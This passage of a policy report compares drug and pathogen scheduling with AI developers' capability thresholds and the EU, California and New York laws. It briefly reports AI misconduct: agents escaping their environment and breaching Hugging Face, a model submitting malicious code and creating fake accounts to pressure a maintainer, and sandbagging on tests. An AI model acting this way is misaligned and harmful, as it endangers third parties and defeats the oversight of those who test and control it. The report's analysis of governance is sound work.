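But the scores describe harm under existing laws. Alcohol scores high partly because it is legal and therefore widely used, and a banned drug may score low partly because the ban works. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, argued that a single ranking cannot tell a government how to schedule drugs. In the threshold rule, the scores help estimate L but not e, the share of harm that stricter control would prevent. They also leave out medical benefits. They are good evidence that the British classes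 did not rank drugs by harm, but much weaker evidence about which class each drug should be in.

### How a strict tier can block its own correction

Under the 1992 test, a drug needed good clinical trials to leave Schedule I, but being in Schedule I made those trials harder to run. To study a Schedule I drug, researchers need a special registration, secure storage and a lawful supply. From 1968 until 2021, the University of Mississippi was the only licensed source of cannabis for American research, and researchers complained that its product was unlike what people were using. With few trials, the evidence stayed limited, and DEA could cite that when it refused the next petition.

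It's hard to say how large this effect has been. In 2017 a National Academies committee concluded that regulatory barriers, including Schedule I status, impede cannabis research. In a 2024 review, GAO examined reported barriers to legal access to psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. Reports like these show that the obstacles exist, but not how many studies they prevented.

Schedule I is far from a complete barrier to research. DEA reported that the number of people registered to study cannabis and its extracts rose from 384 in January 2017 to 542 in January 2019, while cannabis remained in Schedule I. Companies have won FDA approval for several medicines based on cannabis or its active chemicals. A company has a reason to pay for trials of a purified product it can patent, but nobody can patent the ordinary plant, so some of the research might be missing under any schedule. Schedule I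 probably delayed the evidence by years, but no one has separated its effect from that of the lack of commercial sponsors.

State governments supplied much of the evidence that finally changed HHS's position. In its 2023 evaluation, HHS counted more than 30,000 practitioners authorised to recommend cannabis to over six million registered patients. Federal law prohibited that use throughout, so this evidence would not have existed if the federal government had fully enforced the schedule.

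Congress has tried to make cannabis research easier without changing the drug's schedule. A 2022 law created special procedures for approving studies and growing cannabis for them. The April 2026 order goes further by protecting researchers who obtain cannabis from state-licensed suppliers. They still need a registration specific to cannabis, so the move to Schedule III may help them less than it appears to.

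### One drug at a time, or a whole class?

Fentanyl posed the opposite problem, because chemists could change the drug slightly and sell a version that was not yet on any schedule. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily put the whole class of fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I. Temporary scheduling orders normally last two years, or three with an extension, but Congress kept renewing this one.

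Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026) reports that FDA officials told GAO the class could contain close to 24 million chemicals, depending on which variations count. GAO's review of 2020 to 2025 found 95 substances for which DEA needed an HHS evaluation, or about 16 a year. At that rate, evaluating 24 million would take about 1.5 million years. Most will never be made, but regulators can't know in advance which ones dealers will make.

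In July 2025 the HALT Fentanyl Act permanently placed fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I as a class. The case for this is strong because a new variant sold on the street is quite likely to be dangerous and rarely has an established legitimate use. Waiting for evidence about each one would mean learning from overdoses. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026) describes a 2026 DEA plan that names only 7-OH and three related substances. Controlling a fifth would require another decision.

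Critics object that the class probably includes some harmless chemicals and perhaps some useful ones. Research organisations told GAO in 2021 that people could go to prison over substances that later turned out to have little potential for abuse. Others warned of long sentences for trace amounts and of wider racial disparities. The act sets a mandatory minimum of ten years for trafficking 100 grams or more.

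The act also eases registration for research, including for studies at several sites, which should make it easier to discover harmless members of the class. In 2021 the Biden administration had proposed class-wide control with a faster way to remove or reschedule such substances, and without some of the mandatory minimum sentences. Critics of the 2025 act objected that it lacked this faster process. The earlier proposal was better designed, because it would have kept new variants off the market while still letting evidence about a particular chemical change its legal status.

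## How are AI models tiered by dangerous capability today?

AI developers classify their own models against thresholds they wrote and then choose the safeguards, whereas drug regulators classify substances that other people make. The European Union, California and New York have added legal tiers, but they sort models and companies mostly by computing power and revenue.

### From a test result to a tier

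A developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause serious harm with an AI model and how. From this it writes a capability threshold in words, such as "gives a novice real help in making a known biological weapon". It then has to find out whether a particular model can do that. The procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is:

1. Testers prepare a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, and give it the best tools and settings available. This approximates what a determined attacker could get out of it.
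2. They run automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the real one.
3. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
4. The group decides that the model has crossed the threshold, decides that it has not, or asks for a deeper study, which may involve outside evaluators or laboratory trials.
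5. If the model has crossed, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it and how well they work.
6. The group recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

Automated tests measure proxies for the danger, such as whether a model can answer questions about laboratory problems, but the threshold concerns what a person could do with the answers. OpenAI's panel therefore has to judge whether a model's scores mean it has reached the threshold.

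A low test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. Suppose, for illustration, that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰), though the attacker must also recognise it. Anthropic (2026) says on its page of policy updates that some of its early tests left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's approach is to find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or else assume a cautious upper bound on the model's capability.

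Since October 2024 Anthropic has required its staff to make the case that a model is well short of a capability threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. This rightly puts the burden of proof on those who say a model is below the threshold, but the case gets harder to make as models improve. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.

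OpenAI faced the same kind of uncertainty with a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its top tier for hacking ability. OpenAI tightened its safeguards before concluding, after more tests, that the model had reached that tier, as *Path to Astra* (2026) explained on 1 September. Under the threshold rule, being unable to rule out a dangerous capability is a sensible trigger for tighter safeguards when the possible loss is this large.

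### The AI Safety Levels of 2023

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It borrowed the numbered ladder of biosafety levels.

| Level | Models it described | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None in particular |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little practical help beyond what a search engine gives | Published test results, a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, and security against opportunistic thieves |
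| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than with search engines or textbooks, or a low level of autonomy | No release if expert testers find a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and security strong enough to stop most attackers other than states |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

The policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The rough equivalent in biosafety is that a laboratory without a BSL-4 building should not work with Ebola virus.

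Biosafety uses Risk Groups to classify pathogens and biosafety levels to classify safeguards. Anthropic's policy at first used one term for both the hazard and the safeguards, so in 2023 "ASL-3" could mean either a dangerous model or the safeguards around it. In October 2024, Anthropic limited the term to safeguards and began calling the triggers for them "capability thresholds".

Anthropic also described its planned ASL-3 safeguards. To prevent misuse, it would vet users who needed looser restrictions, filter questions and answers automatically, run slower checks on past conversations, and respond rapidly to new jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals). To prevent theft, employees would need other people's approval to access the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, and it remains the baseline for the company's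 safeguards.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds instead of a ranked series of future levels. For each threshold, it separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The latest known version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
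| **Known chemical or biological weapons.** The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it |
| **New chemical or biological weapons.** The model can replace scarce specialists for a well-funded team developing a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extend safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument to a higher standard, covering well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
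| **Misaligned models in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the model, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the overall risk | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
| **Automated research.** The model fully automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI | Ambitious security research, complete logs of critical AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and stronger in-house searches for jailbreaks | A strong argument that no user, thief or insider could cause a catastrophe with the models, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

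RAND, an American research organisation, grades the security of model weights from 1 to 5. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers.

The first two thresholds are two levels of the same danger, and the other two cover different dangers, so a model can cross any of them without crossing all the others. Anthropic no longer specifies a list of controls for industry-wide safety. A developer has to argue that the risk is low and can choose its own controls, much as the World Health Organization now lets laboratories choose theirs based on a risk assessment. The drawback is that companies can disagree about what counts as a strong argument, and Anthropic would like an outside body to judge the arguments.

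Anthropic's safeguards are also least certain for the most dangerous tier, the reverse of biosafety, where requirements are most definite at the top level. Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendation for known weapons but offers no guarantee for automated research, and it does not commit to following the recommendations if competitors don't. It argues that pausing alone could leave the lead to less careful developers, which may be right.

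Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. One is when one of its models crosses the automated research threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them.

The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and how to respond. They must publish a report on the company's risks every three to six months. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models are just as risky, the board and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

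### Has Anthropic crossed its last threshold?

The automated research threshold shows that a trigger can be hard to apply even when it includes a number. It is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the doubling seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

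Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. In the policy's example, effective computing power normally grows 9-fold each year (3-fold from more hardware times 3-fold from better methods), so the threshold would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. The research organisation METR checked this using unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. In the policy's example, a factor of two would mean an 81-fold gain in a year, and 1.97 would mean about 76-fold. No measurement of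 AI progress is precise enough to tell those apart, which is a good reason to put safeguards in place before models reach the threshold.

On 9 November Anthropic published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns one model and the second the company's overall progress. But this leaves a gap, because the policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and a company can apparently cross it before any of its models does.

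By then, Anthropic had completed at least one of the planned safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October it met its goal for an in-house method of finding jailbreaks, which it compared with the results of its public bug bounties. The policy does not make a pause automatic at this threshold, but Anthropic can choose to pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

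### OpenAI's High and Critical tiers

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two tiers in each of three categories. It covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work on a biological threat without human intervention |
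| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months |

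A High model needs strong security while OpenAI develops it. In the first two categories, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This distinction is sensible because a model that can break into well-defended systems may be dangerous to the company training it.

Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds for automated research. An AI that tripled the pace of progress could cross Anthropic's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's, which is a fivefold speed-up, although the companies use different baselines.

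For the Critical tier, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Astra tested that rule. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models and says its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under tighter isolation from the internet and closer monitoring. The monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which showed that a capable model can be dangerous even before release.

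OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's protections as significantly stronger. OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). These steps satisfied the 2025 rule only if the new requirements count as the missing Critical standard, which OpenAI judged for itself.

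OpenAI was already rewriting its safety framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no new version is known to have appeared by early December. On 18 November it published separate safeguards for research, internal use and outside release. They include training without an internet connection and a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

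OpenAI may also loosen its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and the third in September 2025, so some details may have changed again since then.

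Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its tiers critical capability levels. Three cover misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. Two more cover AI research, one for substantially accelerating it and one for fully automating a research team's work. The framework treats the danger of a model undermining human control separately and more tentatively. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a threshold for manipulation, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm.

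Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds set below the critical levels, to leave time to prepare. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before release. At the AI research levels, it also needs one before large-scale use inside the company. Google's own governance bodies decide whether the safety case is adequate. The recommended security rises from RAND security level 2 for the misuse levels to level 4 for full automation of AI research.

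### The legal tiers

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs in the stricter of two tiers if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that condition, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model trained with fewer operations in the stricter tier.

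Developers in that tier must test their models, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter comes much closer than the act itself to tiering models by dangerous capability. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each serious risk, based on what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The risks they must cover include weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. Each developer decides where its tiers begin and end.

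California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Each must publish a report when it releases such a model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain the thresholds the developer uses to identify catastrophic capabilities, but the state does not set them.

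This makes a company's own tiers partly enforceable, since the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the law's revenue threshold, so publicity is probably the stronger deterrent. Companies can also limit which of their commitments are enforceable. Anthropic, for example, handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

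California's SB 53 defines catastrophe much more broadly than OpenAI does. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a developer cannot simply reuse a threshold meant for thousands of casualties.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that it be amended to closely match SB 53. The amended act has the same compute and revenue triggers as SB 53 but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

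| Arrangement | Trigger | Tiers | Safeguards | Who decides | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Dangerous capability, or pace of AI progress | Four thresholds, not a single ladder | ASL-3 or better, plus plans for each threshold | Chief executive and scaling officer | No |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Dangerous capability | Two in each of three categories | Security and misuse safeguards; at Critical, during development too | Leadership, advised by an internal group | No |
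| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3 | Dangerous capability | One level for each misuse risk, two for AI research | Security graded by RAND level, and a safety case | Google's governance bodies | No |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Two | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Developer notifies; Commission can reclassify | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Being in the act's stricter tier and signing | Developer defines them | Developer's own, matched to its tiers | Developer, with Commission oversight | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the act |
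| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Two, for developers | Reports and incident notices; a published framework for large developers | Developer sets thresholds; attorney general enforces | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Two, for developers | Similar, with faster incident notices | Developer sets thresholds; state enforces | From January 2027 |

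In every row, the developer does most of the classifying. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for laws that would go further, with outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies.

### Compute and revenue as substitutes for capability

Legislators chose computing power because it is easy to count without an expert panel. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the EU's threshold and under California's.

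The count of computing used also doesn't depend on how hard anyone looked for dangerous abilities. Test results do, because a developer that tests badly will find few of them.

Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, as in Anthropic's example, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take fewer than 10²⁵ after a little over two years. A new model could then match one that had triggered duties in both places without triggering them in either. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training. A specialised biology model might also be dangerous at a small fraction of either threshold, while a huge general model with good safeguards might pose little risk.

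These faults matter less when crossing the threshold leads only to a check that takes little effort, as with dual-use experiments. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide who must test and report, but a poor way to decide which models need the strongest security. The EU's design is better here because the Commission can correct the presumption in either direction, and the code then sorts models by capability. California has no comparable way to cover a dangerous model that falls below its threshold.

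Revenue is a weaker indicator of a model's capability than computing power is. It is a reasonable measure of who can afford a compliance department, which is the cost side of the threshold rule, but a stolen or misused model does the same damage whoever trained it. If a start-up with billions from investors and few customers trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, California would require reports from it but no safety framework. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue grew from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028, after up to a year of selling its models on that scale.

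## Can AI models be sorted into tiers as pathogens and chemicals are?

Sorting pathogens and chemicals into tiers relies on several facts about them. Phosgene has the same properties in every factory, and a pathogen has much the same properties in every laboratory. Their danger to people can be ranked roughly on one scale. Sealed rooms and locked stores can contain the material, and regulators can find out who has a legitimate use for it. All of these are less true of AI models, and some are barely true at all.

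### Do a model's abilities stay the same?

A trained model's weights are fixed, like a molecule's structure, but what the model can do depends heavily on the software around it. Synopticon Research reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, when it ran inside a generic agent program, and 78% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Across 64 comparisons of this kind, the median difference was 15.6 percentage points and the largest was 48. People may be more likely to publish striking differences, so the typical gap could be smaller. But if a tier began at 60% on CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 would be below the threshold in the generic program and above it in Claude Code.

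Further training can change a model more permanently. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, give the example of Evo 2, a model that works with DNA sequences instead of ordinary language. Its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data. Other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to recognise coronavirus variants that escape immunity. A classification based on Evo 2's original abilities would have been correct, but other people could soon change those abilities.

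Pathogens change too, and biosafety guidance leaves it to laboratories to deal with strains that have become more virulent or drug-resistant. But a single new technique can make many released AI models more capable at once. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping older models trained with similar data and computing power, then testing one from each group whenever such a technique appears. The scheme depends on similar models responding similarly, and the researchers don't yet know whether they do.

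A tier can still be meaningful if it applies to a model together with specified tools, or to the strongest version an attacker could plausibly assemble. OpenAI attempts the latter by testing versions that almost never refuse.

### Can one scale rank models?

Risk Groups already combine severity, spread and treatability into one number, which produces some odd results. AI models are harder to rank because their dangerous abilities call for different safeguards. Cutting a model's internet access might limit its hacking, but it would not stop the model from giving a user harmful advice about biological viruses.

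Even biology is too broad a category for a single score. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 153 participants in which access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models and tasks differed, so the results can't be compared directly, but they suggest that AI has so far helped more with analysis than with laboratory work. People with some university biology may also gain more from AI than complete novices, since they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Chan and colleagues therefore want developers to report results separately for different kinds of user.

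Statisticians can still summarize a model's capability in one number. The *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* combines many tests using item response theory, a method that places models and tests on a common scale of ability and difficulty. It can estimate a model's score even if the model has taken only some of the tests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no such scale has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale. This is a serious problem for claims about how fast AI is improving, but it matters less for tiers, because a regulator only needs to know which models score above a threshold.

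The larger problem is that an average score doesn't show which dangerous abilities a model has. Two models could have the same index score, one because it is excellent at hacking and the other because it is excellent at virology, and they would need different safeguards. AI companies are right to set separate thresholds for each danger. American health officials did something similar when they kept foreign animal diseases out of their ranking of human pathogens.

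### Can safeguards contain a model?

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can monitor how people use the model, block some requests and withdraw it. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall the copies. Chan and colleagues argue that this makes every later safeguard unenforceable, because monitoring, output filters and withdrawal all require the developer to control the model.

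Developers of biological AI tools have not been limiting access according to how dangerous the tools are. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 such tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, and there was no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it. Researchers have tried to alter published weights to make further training less effective, but attackers who understood the method recovered some of the blocked abilities.

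The closest precedent for an open model is a scientific paper, such as one on bird flu, because nobody can withhold its details once it is published. A developer likewise has to decide an open model's tier before releasing it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse of a wrongly classified model causes $100 million of damage a month and that the developer notices after three months. If the developer can withdraw the model, the loss is $300 million. If the weights are public and stay useful to attackers for three years, the loss is $3.6 billion. Under the threshold rule, with the same C and e, a regulator should pick the stricter tier for the open model at one-twelfth of the probability required for the model that can be withdrawn.

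AI models also differ from pathogens in that an AI agent can search for a way out of containment, whereas a virus escapes through a leaking drain or someone's mistake. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face had first escaped their intended environment. Containment for such agents has to withstand deliberate attempts to escape, which no biosafety level was designed to do.

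### The same class of model under different safeguards

Anthropic's releases in 2026 followed the same logic as procedure-based biosafety, in which the safeguards depend on the work as well as the pathogen.

In April Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. These organisations used it to secure their own software. On 9 June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company announced the general release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

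| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Selected organisations | The general public |
| Main safeguard | Choosing the users | Sending some requests to a weaker model |
| What could go wrong | A trusted user misuses it or lets someone else in | The system fails to recognise a dangerous request |

A tier based only on capability would have treated the two models alike. Anthropic instead varied the safeguards according to who was using the models and for what, which let far more people benefit from the second model. It is harder to judge whether the initial restriction was necessary. In June, Epoch AI reported in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the ability to exploit software flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The restriction gave defenders a two-month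 head start, which was useful even if the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute in July shows the effect of removing safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

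Testers often have to switch safeguards off, because otherwise they would measure the safeguards instead of what the model can do. That makes testing one of the riskiest uses of a model, much as growing a pathogen to identify it is riskier than treating the infected patient. Testing should therefore have its own, stricter containment, whatever tier the model is in for ordinary use.

### How should benefits count?

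The chemical weapons schedules put widely used chemicals such as phosgene in looser tiers. Applying that approach literally to AI would keep every general-purpose model out of the top tier, because even a model that could help start a pandemic would also write software and summarise documents for millions of people.

Caputo and colleagues would set a model's tier by its potential harm and only then ask whether the benefits justify releasing it. This order is better for AI. If benefits counted toward the tier, a developer could always forecast medical breakthroughs to argue for a lower one, and it would have a strong incentive to do so. Benefits and harms are also hard to compare, since that can mean weighing economic growth or reduced loneliness against deaths from a terrorist attack.

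Benefits are easier to count for a particular use, as with the chemical weapons treaty's exception for small medical shipments of saxitoxin. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes something comparable for AI. The same question about a virus's surface proteins could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack, and nothing in its wording shows which. Wybitul would sort a model's answers into categories and ask users for proof of who they are before giving the riskier ones:

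| Risk of the answer | Example | What the user must show |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic biology | Nothing |
| Moderate | Gene-editing protocols | Identity |
| High | Details of viral surface proteins | A biosafety certificate |

Experts could start from biosafety levels, dual-use research policy and the chemical schedules, but they would have to break their categories into smaller pieces of knowledge. A Risk Group, for example, covers everything about a pathogen, including facts in any textbook.

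Identity checks cost less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The burden on biologists would be much heavier than this figure suggests, because it counts queries rather than people. Wybitul also acknowledges that the system would link people's names to their questions, and that researchers in some countries have no suitable certificate. Nobody has tested whether software can reliably sort answers into these categories, and a dishonest insider would pass the check. Verification is still a promising way to avoid refusing researchers without helping attackers, but it works only for models that stay on the developer's servers.

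### Tiers based on expected harm

Several proposals would apply tiers to AI more directly. Caputo and colleagues would classify systems by expected harm as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" or "unacceptable". In their illustration, an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm could be acceptable, but a 95% chance would be unacceptable. For serious harm, a 1% chance could be acceptable, but a 5% chance would be unacceptable.

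The developer would then add safeguards until the system dropped into an acceptable tier. It could choose them from a menu, comparing the cost of each with the risk it removes. Alternatively, a regulator could require particular safeguards regardless of cost. Caputo and colleagues think this might work better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk.

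They consider cybersecurity the best candidate for numerical tiers. Organisations already report attacks, and AI will probably cause many small incidents before it causes a large one, so analysts can correct their estimates as incidents occur. Loss of human control has no similar series of small incidents to learn from, and its possible outcomes vary enormously.

Expected harm is the right thing to measure, because it depends on the users and the setting as well as the model. But using it in the example requires distinguishing a 1% chance of serious harm from a 5% chance, which would take many releases to do from experience. If each of 20 similar models had a 5% chance of causing serious harm, there would still be a 36% chance that none of them did (0.95²⁰). Twenty harmless releases would therefore be weak evidence that the true figure was 1%.

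If safeguards can lower a system's tier, a company that overestimates them will place its model too low, and outsiders who see only the final tier won't know why. Publishing the tier both before and after safeguards would help, and it would keep a model's hazard separate from its safeguards, as Risk Groups are kept separate from biosafety levels.

Caputo and colleagues also point out that society bears the combined risk from all AI companies. If ten companies each kept to an independent 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one of them caused it would be nearly 10%. Tiers for individual systems can't limit this combined risk unless someone calculates it across companies.

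### Tiers for biological tools and training data

Chan and colleagues propose tiers for AI used in biology. They consider what someone could misuse a capability to do, how easily people can get access to it, and how serious the consequences could be:

| Tier | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| High | Gene editing; redesigning genes or proteins in ways that could evade checks on DNA orders; running laboratory experiments automatically |
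| Moderate to high | Predicting biological risks, which someone could reverse to look for dangerous designs |
| Moderate | General protein design; genetic circuits; drug screening |
| Low | Data analysis; library screening |

For each capability, the scheme also lists the point where a safeguard would work best, such as the company that makes the DNA or the person who authorises an experiment. This is the most useful part of the scheme because many biological models can't refuse a request. They process biological sequences rather than text and have no information about what the user intends.

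The tiers are rougher. Chan and colleagues call them a heuristic, not a validated scoring system, and give no cut-offs. They also say the right tier depends on context, so protein design moves up from Moderate if the user can order DNA or let the system run experiments by itself. Gene editing is in the top tier because of what it could do to pathogens, though much of it is ordinary medical research. Applying the table as a fixed list would over-classify that research, much as NIH did with tuberculosis projects in 2025.

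Another option is to sort the training data into levels. Most biological data could stay open, while the most dangerous data would be available only to vetted researchers or kept out of models entirely. Chan and colleagues recommend that developers classify their data by risk and exclude some of it, such as restricted pathogen sequences. Developers can do this before a model exists, without having to predict what it will be able to do.

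The evidence so far suggests that filtering training data helps only a little by itself. Evo 2 regained some of what its developers had left out. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, also removed sensitive sequences from its training data, but testers still got it to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial information in a large share of attempts. Public data, like public model weights, can't be recalled. Levels would probably do the most good for new, unpublished data that is unusually dangerous.

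### OpenAI's case for perplexity

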